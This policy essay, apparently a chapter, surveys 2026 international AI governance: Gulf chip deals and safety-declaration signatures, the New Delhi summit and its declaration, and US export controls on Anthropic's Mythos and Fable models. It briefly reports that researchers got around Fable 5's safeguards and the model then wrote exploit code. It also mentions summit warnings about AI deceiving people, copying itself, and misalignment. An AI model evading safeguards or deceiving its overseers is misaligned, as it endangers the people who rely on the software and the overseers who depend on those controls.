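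Humain expects the 84 MW in its Nvidia deal to power about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for each company in 2025 would need roughly 110 MW, so G42's share would have used little more than half the capacity of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The estimate is rough because newer chips draw different amounts of power, but it suggests why the UAE wanted more than a one-off approval.

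Energy wealth has also proved less useful than it sounds. In November 2026, a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain $667 million. Most of the loan pays for substations and power lines that could one day serve 1 GW, and the rest pays for about 25 MW of chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) takes this as a sign that the kingdom is short of timely grid connections. That seems right, though developers of large sites normally finance power lines years before the chips anyway.

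The war with Iran has weakened the Gulf's other selling point, its safety. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its location. Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country and were considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

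### What Gulf governments say about the danger

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which describes the risk of AI models deceiving people and copying themselves. They have rarely used such language in their own forums.

The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave the clearest statement of an Emirati view in 2023, when he compared overregulation to the old resistance to the printing press. On the four questions, he named delay as the harm, blamed governments for it, wanted them to hold back, and hoped that the region would then not miss another technology. He said this before AI agents had attacked real systems in tests, and may well put it differently today. In September 2026 the UAE signed the leaders' call for control of frontier AI, so its government now at least accepts a more worried text.

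Saudi Arabia has preferred to build institutions. It has held a Global AI Summit in Riyadh since 2020 under the slogan of AI for the good of humanity, which is compatible with almost any view of the risks. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, it presented a Riyadh centre for AI ethics and research and a plan to link training centres in different countries. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) covers the Saudi remarks in one sentence, so the speaker may have said more about danger. The remarks as reported name no harm and no responsible party. They do offer countries without frontier AI training for officials and researchers, which is more practical than most offers. In the same debate, Singapore's foreign minister asked for safeguards to keep people in control, and Germany's wanted common safety requirements for the most capable models.

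The US–UAE agreement answers the four questions much more specifically. The harm is that China could obtain chips or use them remotely. The UAE government and the cloud providers are responsible for checking customers and preventing diversion. Poorer countries are promised computing power as a service, sold from the campus, which is within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population. Malaysia's foreign minister told the same UN debate that the Global South cannot become just "a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, but the Gulf states are betting that hosting data centres will eventually give them a say.

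### Why sign a safety text?

One explanation is that Gulf governments sign in order to look reliable to Washington. Another is that they are worried about the technology. They may also want standing as hosts and mediators, in AI as in other diplomacy. The record of signatures allows a rough test:

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Leaders' call, September 2026 (first list) | US treatment on AI chips |
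|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No licence for government and listed companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Approvals for named companies |
| Bahrain | No | No | No | Yes | No comparable exemption |
| Qatar | No | No | No | No | No comparable exemption |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |

A government that needs to be trusted with dangerous technology has an obvious reason to sign a text about its risks, and the timing suggests that the Gulf states wanted to reassure Washington. The US licence requirement for chip exports to the Middle East began only weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and G42 made its safety pledges in Seoul while chips were still hard to get. When Washington approved exports in November 2025, the UAE's ambassador presented the decision as proof of "the confidence that underpins our collaboration" (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement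 by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

But there is little sign that Washington gives credit for such signatures. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register explains at some length why the UAE deserved better treatment. It cites military cooperation against Iran, investment in the United States and Emirati export controls, but no summit declaration or company safety framework. Singapore is a better test, because it had endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, joined the network of safety institutes and signed the September 2026 call. That November the US government put Singapore on a list of five countries that need new chip licences, because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. The list also included Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, but no Gulf state, Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*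 (2026).

Washington's influence may be easier to see in which states did not sign. Of the four texts, Saudi Arabia endorsed only the two that the United States also endorsed. The UAE signed all four, and had held its chip exemption for two months by the time of the leaders' call. Humain still needed American approval for its next shipments, so a Saudi foreign minister had more reason to avoid a text about international control that Washington had not joined. I would not put much weight on this explanation, because Türkiye had the same record as Saudi Arabia until 2025 and then signed the call. Saudi Arabia may also have been slow to sign, or nobody may have asked it to.

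Bahrain does not fit this pattern. It has no exemption and it signed, although it also has few chips at stake.

 

A country that hosts frontier systems has good reason to be concerned about the danger. If thieves stole a model from the Abu Dhabi campus, or a developer lost control of one there, the United Arab Emirates would face the emergency first. Yet the Gulf states and their companies have mostly not taken the steps that require more than a signature. No Gulf state belongs to the institute network, and only one of the two Emirati companies that made pledges in Seoul had published its safety framework by the end of 2025. Bahrain had signed none of these texts before the September call. Its decision to sign could reflect new alarm after the summer's incidents, but signing required no further action.

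The wish for standing explains the Emirati record quite well, because a government that wants to take part in every discussion signs nearly everything. It also fits a detail in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most countries on the first list signed through a president or prime minister, while Bahrain, the UAE and Türkiye signed through their foreign ministers. The wish for standing does not explain well why Qatar, the Gulf's most experienced mediator, and Saudi Arabia, its keenest host of AI meetings, were missing from that list. Perhaps Saudi Arabia seeks standing through its own institutions and gains little from joining a list that another country started.

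Better evidence would come from cases where different motives would lead to different actions. If the aim is reassurance, records of the licence talks should show American officials asking about safety pledges, and Emirati interest should fade now that the exemption is in place. A government that fears the technology would adopt measures no partner had requested, such as creating a national testing body or requiring outside testing of frontier models before they run on its territory. One that mainly wants standing would push for a secretariat or a summit in the Gulf and care less about what the text says. The strongest evidence would come from a safety measure that a Gulf government could adopt alone and that Washington opposed, but no such case has arisen so far.

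### Do chip licences matter more than declarations?

Summit signatures may deserve less attention than the security conditions on chips, which arguably constrain the Gulf states far more. Those conditions have legal force, and the US government can refuse further shipments. Because of them, the UAE has given up AI ties with China, and G42 may have to become an American company. Nothing that the UAE signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris had a comparable effect. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, wants Washington to codify the security standards so that other emerging markets choose American technology too. That would extend the same kind of control well beyond the Gulf.

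This describes power correctly, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore safety texts, because the known conditions are about who holds and uses the chips. They help against misuse by a hostile state or a disguised customer, but an approved American company could train a model in Abu Dhabi and lose control of it without breaking any of them. The full terms may go further, but sources would not describe the specific security conditions when Hawkins reported the 2025 approvals in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

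The conditions also change with American politics. Joe Biden's officials capped chip sales to many countries, including the UAE, but let companies exceed the caps in exchange for security commitments. Trump's officials stopped enforcing that policy and later gave the UAE its exemption, partly as thanks for its help against Iran, a reason unrelated to the danger from AI.

The customer checks and reporting duties could still serve safety. A regulator could use them to learn who is running very large training jobs, and any agreement on capability thresholds would need that information. The US government could make outside testing a condition of chip exports, which would bind the Gulf at once. A Gulf government could try to set the same condition for its data-centre tenants, since about 4.8 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus is still unbuilt and American companies want the space. But its bargaining position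 has weakened since the missile attacks, and a tenant who disliked the terms could look for a site further from Iran.

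## New Delhi, 2026: access and development first

India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, then hosted its own summit in February 2026. Its main aim was economic. In a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, had called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to become rich "before they grow old". A government that believes this will see any delay as harmful, including delay for safety.

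India also wanted much higher attendance. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while Alanoca and Okolo put it at 600,000. Most of these people presumably came for the exhibition, and Brookings calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". But civil society groups could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and technology executives, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026).

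### Who led the work on safety

The organisers divided the agenda into seven "chakras", or pillars, each with a working group. India chaired all seven groups alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Brazil and Japan were the foreign co-chairs of the group on safe and trusted AI. Japan was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, but Brazil had joined none of the initiatives that began in Seoul, so this was its most prominent role so far in the summits' safety work.

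The best account of the group comes from *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), slides that the Brazilian non-profit Data Privacy Brasil showed to other civil society organisations on 6 February. By then the group had two products, an open repository called the AI Safety Commons and a guidance note that mentioned "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or developers must never allow.

According to the slides, Brazil was trying to widen the discussion of safety to include development and sovereignty. Data Privacy Brasil itself wanted the focus to move from extreme events to "structural harms". Its worries about the summit included the dominance of existential risk and autonomous weapons, which it called priorities of the Global North. Existential risk did not end up dominating the summit's declaration.

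South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, and Singapore's Josephine Teo co-chaired a meeting of a related forum, the Global Partnership on AI, in New Delhi on 20 February. GPAI (2026) published their summary.

### Seven pillars

The declaration has a short passage on each pillar, and each passage mentions at least one new initiative. The table follows the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

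| Pillar | What governments favoured | New initiative | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable connectivity and AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI, with open-source applications "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses | Took note |
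| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Recognised |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | Network of AI-for-science institutions | Took note |
| Access for social empowerment | AI that helps all sections of society | Platform for exchanging knowledge | Took note |
| Human capital | Skills, AI literacy, training for officials | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | Took note |
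| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient, affordable systems | Voluntary principles and an infrastructure playbook | Recognised the principles, took note of the playbook |

Governments named no sum of money, amount of computing power or deadline under any pillar. Modi and the BRICS leaders had praised open-source AI in general, but in New Delhi governments were careful to endorse only open-source *applications*, which could mean a farming app rather than the model behind it.

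### Three sentences on security

Governments warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, but in New Delhi they wrote only three sentences about security. In the first, they called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust and getting the most benefit from the technology. That is a reason to want security even if AI poses no great danger, since people don't use products they distrust.

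In the second sentence, governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not specify what these are aspects of or who should work to understand them. "Security" can mean stopping thieves from copying a model, protecting a bank from an attacker who uses one, or keeping a model from acting against its own developer. "Potential" weakens the phrase further. "Remains" implies that the subject mattered before, which is about as close as the declaration comes to acknowledging the earlier summits' work on severe risk.

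In the rest of the second sentence, governments turned to remedies, recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Under voluntary measures, companies lead on safeguards and decide whether to have any. In the third sentence, governments recognised the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note. The Commons is a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. The note refers to red lines, but governments did not repeat that reference.

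On the four questions, the passage therefore names no harm, assigns no responsibility, and favours study and voluntary effort. Its offer to countries without frontier AI is the most useful part, because a regulator in Kenya or Indonesia could use free tests to check a hospital chatbot. But public benchmarks are a poor test of whether a new model can help build a biological weapon. Finding that out requires access to the model before release and tests that the developer has not seen. Brazil, India and Indonesia were still outside the network best placed to arrange either.

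### What changed after 10 February

In mid-January the European Commission signalled that it intended to enter discussions on the text (Austrian Parliament, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). By 10 February the Council of the EU was circulating a draft labelled "revised", and three days later its officials sent delegations the same wording for endorsement.

The three sentences on security are identical in that draft and the final version. Elsewhere, the editors made small changes to spelling, grammar and punctuation, removed a blank left for the number of countries, and added international organisations to the heading of the list of endorsers.

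The text that leaders commented on in their 19 February speeches had therefore been fixed for at least nine days. Any serious argument about its content must have happened earlier, and few traces of it are public. The most suggestive are changes of name. In the slides of 6 February, the second pillar was *inclusion* for social empowerment and the third was *safe* and trustworthy AI. In the draft, they had become "access for social empowerment" and "secure and trusted AI", and the AI Safety Commons had become the Trusted AI Commons. The final declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "inclusive".

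In Paris, American officials had objected to references to inclusivity, and Vice-President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing" about safety. They may have influenced the changes, but India could also have made them unprompted, either to win an American signature or because it preferred the new words. The slides may also have used informal names.

### Ninety countries, including the United States

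India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The total then kept rising:

- On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text, The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported.
- Later that month the count reached 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The news outlet EnterpriseAM counted two international organisations alongside the 89 countries, which makes 91 endorsers in all.
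- The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia, Kenya, the UAE, China and every G7 member signed. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel. Nigeria did not, although it had endorsed the texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Türkiye, South Africa, Qatar and Bahrain did not sign either. Saudi Arabia signed after staying out of the Paris statement, which the United States had also refused. Both countries had now endorsed the other three main summit texts.

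The American signature is the hardest to explain, because Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether in his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". In *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), the European Commission presented the EU's signature as a way to strengthen global AI governance. Both could sign because the declaration neither creates any governance nor rules it out.

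Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal international structures. That is plausible but incomplete, since the United States refused the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The content had also changed: governments supported a UN dialogue and wrote at length about inclusiveness in Paris, but in New Delhi they left out the UN, promised to respect national sovereignty, and discussed energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. Washington could therefore sign without accepting much that it had objected to a year earlier.

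The United States also used the summit to promote American technology. Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best available systems, and that trying to build everything at home would leave them behind. He promised them ownership of American-built infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." He announced a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. He also announced financing through five institutions, including the US Export-Import Bank and a World Bank fund, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

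For many developing countries, this offer was more practical than anything in the declaration. But owning a data centre gives a government little independence if it needs an American licence to buy more chips, or if Washington can cut off the model running there. Four months later, Washington briefly did this to foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models.

Kratsios also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches large companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The first claim is somewhat plausible for rules that every start-up must follow, but much less so for duties that begin at 10^26 operations of training compute, which only the largest developers reach. The second is harder to support, because he named money and technical skills as the extra barriers that developing countries face, and safety rules for Californian laboratories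 don't cause a shortage of either.

### Modi's three proposals

Modi spoke twice on 19 February. In the opening address, published as PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and placed India in the second group: "India does not see fear in AI. India sees fortune in AI." He rejected the view that AI is a strategic asset to develop in secret, and wanted code to be open so that millions of young people could make it safer. He also asked for labels on AI-generated content and more protection for children.

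The prime minister was more cautious at the leaders' plenary, where he made three proposals, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*.

Modi first called for a global framework for the data used to train AI, one that respects "data sovereignty". The proposal combines two separate concerns, ownership and quality. In the opening address he had said that data belongs to those who generate it, which would give India a claim on companies that train on Indian data. He summed up the concern about quality as "garbage in, garbage out". Better data would reduce bias and error but do less to stop people misusing a capable model. Developers could reduce that risk by using a data framework to keep dangerous biological research out of training sets, but Modi did not propose this.

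Modi then asked AI platforms to replace the "black box" with a "glass box", in which others can see and verify the safety rules. He was talking about companies' rules, not the poorly understood internal workings of a model, which researchers often mean by "black box". His request is close to what sixteen companies promised in Seoul, which was to publish safety frameworks, but it goes further because outsiders would also have to be able to check whether companies follow their rules. That requires an inspector with access to each company's tests and records. Modi did not say who that would be, and the declaration, with its industry-led voluntary measures, does not provide one.

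Modi's last proposal was that AI needs "clear human values and guidance". He illustrated it with the paperclip problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. Modi explained that the machine may sacrifice all the world's resources to that goal. It would do so without hating anyone or malfunctioning in the usual sense, because its makers left everything else they cared about out of the goal they gave it.

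This describes catastrophic misalignment, and India's prime minister said it to world leaders at a summit whose declaration does not mention the subject. In Paris he had only remarked that some people worry about machines more intelligent than humans. India's leadership therefore knew of the problem and raised it. His remedy, however, mostly restates the problem. Everyone agrees that an AI system should have human values, but developers do not know how to instil them reliably or check that they have succeeded. Modi added, "Direction must always be set by humans," but he proposed no test or duty to ensure this.

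The two speeches are also in some tension, because open code is ill-suited to a machine that could consume the world's resources. Modi did not say at what point that danger might outweigh the benefit of having more people look for faults.

Modi ended with India's own resources: 38,000 graphics processors in service under the national AI mission, with 24,000 more to come within six months.

### Lula asks for the United Nations

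President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil spoke straight after Modi. Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), on his official website, quotes his main line: "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination." In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), Lula lists many more harms than Modi, including autonomous weapons, disinformation in elections, child sexual abuse material, violence against women and insecure work. He held technology companies responsible, arguing that their business model depends on taking personal data and making money from content that radicalises people, while Brazilians and others get too little in return for their data.

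Lula reminded the leaders that 2.6 billion people were still offline and that 660 million might lack electricity in 2030. He said Brazil had taken part in China's initiative for an international AI cooperation organisation and was in dialogue with the Global Partnership on AI, but that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", as translated in ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*.

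His list did not include loss of control or biological weapons. The closest item was autonomous weapons, but people usually fear what armies will order those machines to do. He did say that inventions such as aviation, genetic engineering and the use of the atom can "cast shadows on the destiny of humanity", and that AI raises this challenge to a new level.

Three of the summit's most prominent speakers compared AI to nuclear technology and drew different lessons. Lula concluded that inventions raise ethical and political questions, and Modi that a powerful technology can destroy or help depending on how people guide it. Kratsios regretted that countries had abandoned nuclear power and the abundance it could have brought. None of them drew the lesson that seems most relevant to catastrophic risk, that governments dealt with the nuclear danger through inspections and limits on who could have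 the most dangerous materials.

Brazil got little of what Lula wanted. Dias (2026) notes in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. Governments called instead for "multistakeholder engagement", which gives companies and other groups a part alongside states. Brazil can hardly object to that in principle, since companies and civil society sit on the committee that steers its own internet policy. But it fears that in practice the largest companies will bargain directly with the largest states. Dias cites a report that Lula was reluctant to sign, though Brazil eventually did.

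India and Brazil signed an agreement on digital infrastructure and AI, but India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and Brazil had no part in those talks. Rafael Zanatta, the director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Modi's industrial policy was "very much aligned with what the US wants". Lula was not entirely hostile to American companies. After his speech he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and described his plans to attract data-centre investment.

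### What companies and the access charter promise

Global Government Forum describes two voluntary promises that companies made, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies include frontier developers and Indian firms.

Under the first, they will jointly produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, to help governments make better policy. Under the second, they will help develop data sets, benchmarks and expertise for testing how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. They keep "flexibility" over tools and methods.

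Neither promise is about severe risk. Companies had agreed in Seoul to hold back a model that was too risky, but the New Delhi promises would not commit them to stop anything, whatever the studies found. The language tests could still help with safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Yoruba, and a country whose languages nobody tests would learn of the failure later than others. The companies can choose whether to look for such failures or only for clumsy translations.

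The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI requires even less of governments. The declaration calls it a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems, all within national laws. Governments only took note of the charter, so endorsing the declaration does not oblige any country to share processors or data sets. A year earlier in Paris, the partnership Current AI had at least started with $400 million. It is odd that a summit devoted to access produced a weaker text on access than its predecessor.

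The large sums went to India itself. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm Jio announced $109.8 billion of investment over seven years, and the Adani Group announced $100 billion by 2035, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit*. These investments may do a great deal for Indian development, but they do nothing directly for Kenya or Bolivia, for which India also claimed to speak.

India's approach abroad closely resembled its policy at home. The national AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute, and "innovation over restraint" is one of their seven principles. The New Delhi company commitments fit that model well, since firms cooperate and supply evidence, and the government decides later whether it needs rules. This works tolerably for harms that build up slowly, such as job losses,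 because officials have time to react, but it suits catastrophic risks badly because the catastrophe itself could be the first clear evidence of the danger.

India does regulate AI where it already sees harm. It has made labels compulsory for AI-generated content, as Modi asked other countries to do. A Mumbai artist told DW that the rule felt like a "straightjacket". The government thus imposed a legal duty on individual artists while letting frontier developers decide on their own safeguards.

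### Too general to protect anyone?

Critics thought the declaration was too weak to matter. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises", Khaleej Times reports. She said American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Hickok and colleagues fault the declaration for ignoring human rights and lacking a way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments. In Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Marília Maciel adds that the new charters and platforms crowd a field where projects from earlier summits already lack follow-through.

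Few of these critics wanted a return to the 2023 warnings about catastrophic risk. Data Privacy Brasil complained that officials treat AI harms as technical accidents and let safety institutes sideline human rights. The declaration satisfied neither rights advocates nor those worried about catastrophic risk, because it left out discrimination and surveillance as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

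Brookings is more positive and argues that safety persisted as practical work on testing and standards, but its evidence varies in strength. The declaration's phrase about "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI is very weak evidence of this. American guidance on safe AI in federal agencies is domestic and mostly concerns ordinary reliability and rights. Brookings also says the renamed American institute still convenes the international network, though Britain had taken over as coordinator in December 2025.

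Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, including its discussion of capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. The OECD was preparing a second version of the framework companies use to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct. At side events, specialists discussed how to test models that already score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks. Alanoca and Okolo see side events becoming a more established meeting place for the safety community.

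Brookings is right that the technical work continued, but it did so mostly outside the governments' negotiations. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, had written a foreword to Bengio's report, but the declaration from the summit his government hosted does not mention it. Technical work can do well for quite a while without a declaration, but it runs into difficulty when a test finds something alarming and someone has to decide whether a company may release the model.

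The best defence of the summit is that getting everyone to sign was an achievement in itself. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that it is good for the world not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China, and that India rejects this view most confidently. After the United States refused to sign in Paris, India got both powers to sign the same text. If governments ever need a rule about stolen models or dangerous training runs, it will have to apply in nearly every country with a large data centre, and being used to agreeing could help them reach one.

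That defence would be more persuasive if the agreement had required anyone to give something up. India also joined a US-led supply-chain group in the same period, which is hard to reconcile with rejecting the race. It is also unclear that such a broad text had to contain so little. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya had all signed warnings about severe risks in 2023 and 2024, when the American government also supported such warnings. Washington's position changed more visibly than any other between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, so the omission of catastrophic risk is weak evidence that developing countries had refused to discuss it.

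The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can largely start again. Switzerland's president confirmed in New Delhi that Geneva would host in 2027 and named the UAE as host for 2028. Hickok and colleagues treat the Emirati plan as unconfirmed, but the plan supports the view that the UAE signs summit texts partly for standing, since as host it would soon be able to write one.

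## March to August 2026: cut-off fears, cyber risk and the first UN dialogue

In New Delhi in February 2026, governments treated access to AI mainly as a means of economic growth. By April, it had also become a question of national defence. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and withheld it from the public. Hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the same software in countries that had no part in building Mythos and could not test it.

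### Who could use the strongest cyber model

Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix security holes in their own systems. In a June commentary, Chatham House counted 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 others that Anthropic had not named. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access and published an evaluation in April. The EU received an offer of access after talks, but on 1 July it was still negotiating and had access only to OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which would still leave most countries without access.

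Whoever finds a software flaw first has an advantage, because a defender can write a patch and an attacker can break in until everyone has installed one. Countries outside Glasswing benefit when a partner repairs widely used software, because the patch reaches their computers too. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a tax system that a contractor in Jakarta wrote for the Indonesian government. A government that has never used the model also can't easily judge how long it has before criminals get something similar.

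Chatham House illustrated how quickly such damage spreads with the example of a 2017 worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. The hospitals were accidental victims, so a country can suffer badly from a cyberattack meant for somebody else.

Chatham House argued that middle powers could respond in two ways. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. Or they could coordinate with one another by sharing information about threats through the existing network of AI safety institutes, setting up cross-border rapid response teams, and bargaining with companies as a bloc. It preferred coordination, partly because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

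The US government proved that last point nine days later. The positive case for coordination is weaker, because the network was not designed for political action, as Chatham House accepts, and India, Brazil and the Gulf states don't belong to it. Even a well-organised bloc would have to ask an American company for access to the model.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both under export controls in a letter to the company, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order took effect immediately and covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable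 way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for all users, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

An American official told Axios that another company claimed to have got around the safeguards on Mythos, and that the government had already tried and failed to make Anthropic pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Fable, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write that code. If so, foreigners could get the capabilities the order denied them from a Chinese developer instead.

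Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the government lifted the controls after the company added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which suggests the vulnerability was fairly narrow. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to future models, so the filter may not have been the only reason the controls were lifted.

Washington let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so foreign users lost access to it for no longer than Americans did. Their governments had more reason to worry about the principle, since the order had singled out their citizens by nationality and some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 first.

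They also could not have predicted it. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order disclaims any compulsory licensing, according to the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Ten days later the government blocked a model under its export powers instead. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself accepted that a government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

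Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that both that episode and the June cut-off branded allies as adversaries and sent them looking for alternatives to American technology. He counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Most of these presumably began before June, so the cut-off strengthened an existing movement. South Korea's new AI policy chief cited it as a reason to keep building Korean models.

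### "Trusted partners" at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, starting three days after the controls were introduced. India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and Egypt attended as partner countries. On the last day, the heads of several AI companies joined a working session on access to frontier models and threats such as cyberterrorism, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group (2026).

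The main idea was to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Delegates raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner, arguing that G7 countries could use the models to protect themselves better against rivals such as China (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If they were companies, a country's largest bank might have access while its government's cyber agency did not.

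CEPA, a Washington think tank, thought that allied cooperation might be the only realistic solution, since a complete ban on foreign access is hard to enforce and China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway. But it warned that access would then become a privilege. That risk is greatest for countries such as India and Brazil, which were guests at the summit and don't belong to the alliances that most G7 members have with the United States.

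The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Their most detailed AI commitments were about children, including age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse material. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own framework for companies to report on AI safety, which had been updated only the month before.

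### Pax Silica grows, and India asks about the "kill switch"

India took up the question of access a week later, at a meeting of Pax Silica in Washington. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding founding declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India joined during the New Delhi summit in February, when the group's organisers rejected "weaponised dependency" (*India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"*). The UAE and Qatar also joined early in 2026, though Qatar had endorsed none of the four main AI summit texts.

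In March the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the group aimed to offer trusted partners the full range of American AI technology, with no licensing requirements yet. Three months later, the order on Fable and Mythos applied to India, South Korea and even Britain, although all three were members.

The June summit went ahead with that order still in force. Ten new partners joined, including Argentina, Chile, Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24. Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Mexico did not join. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the odd omission of Canada and Mexico among the common criticisms of the group. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

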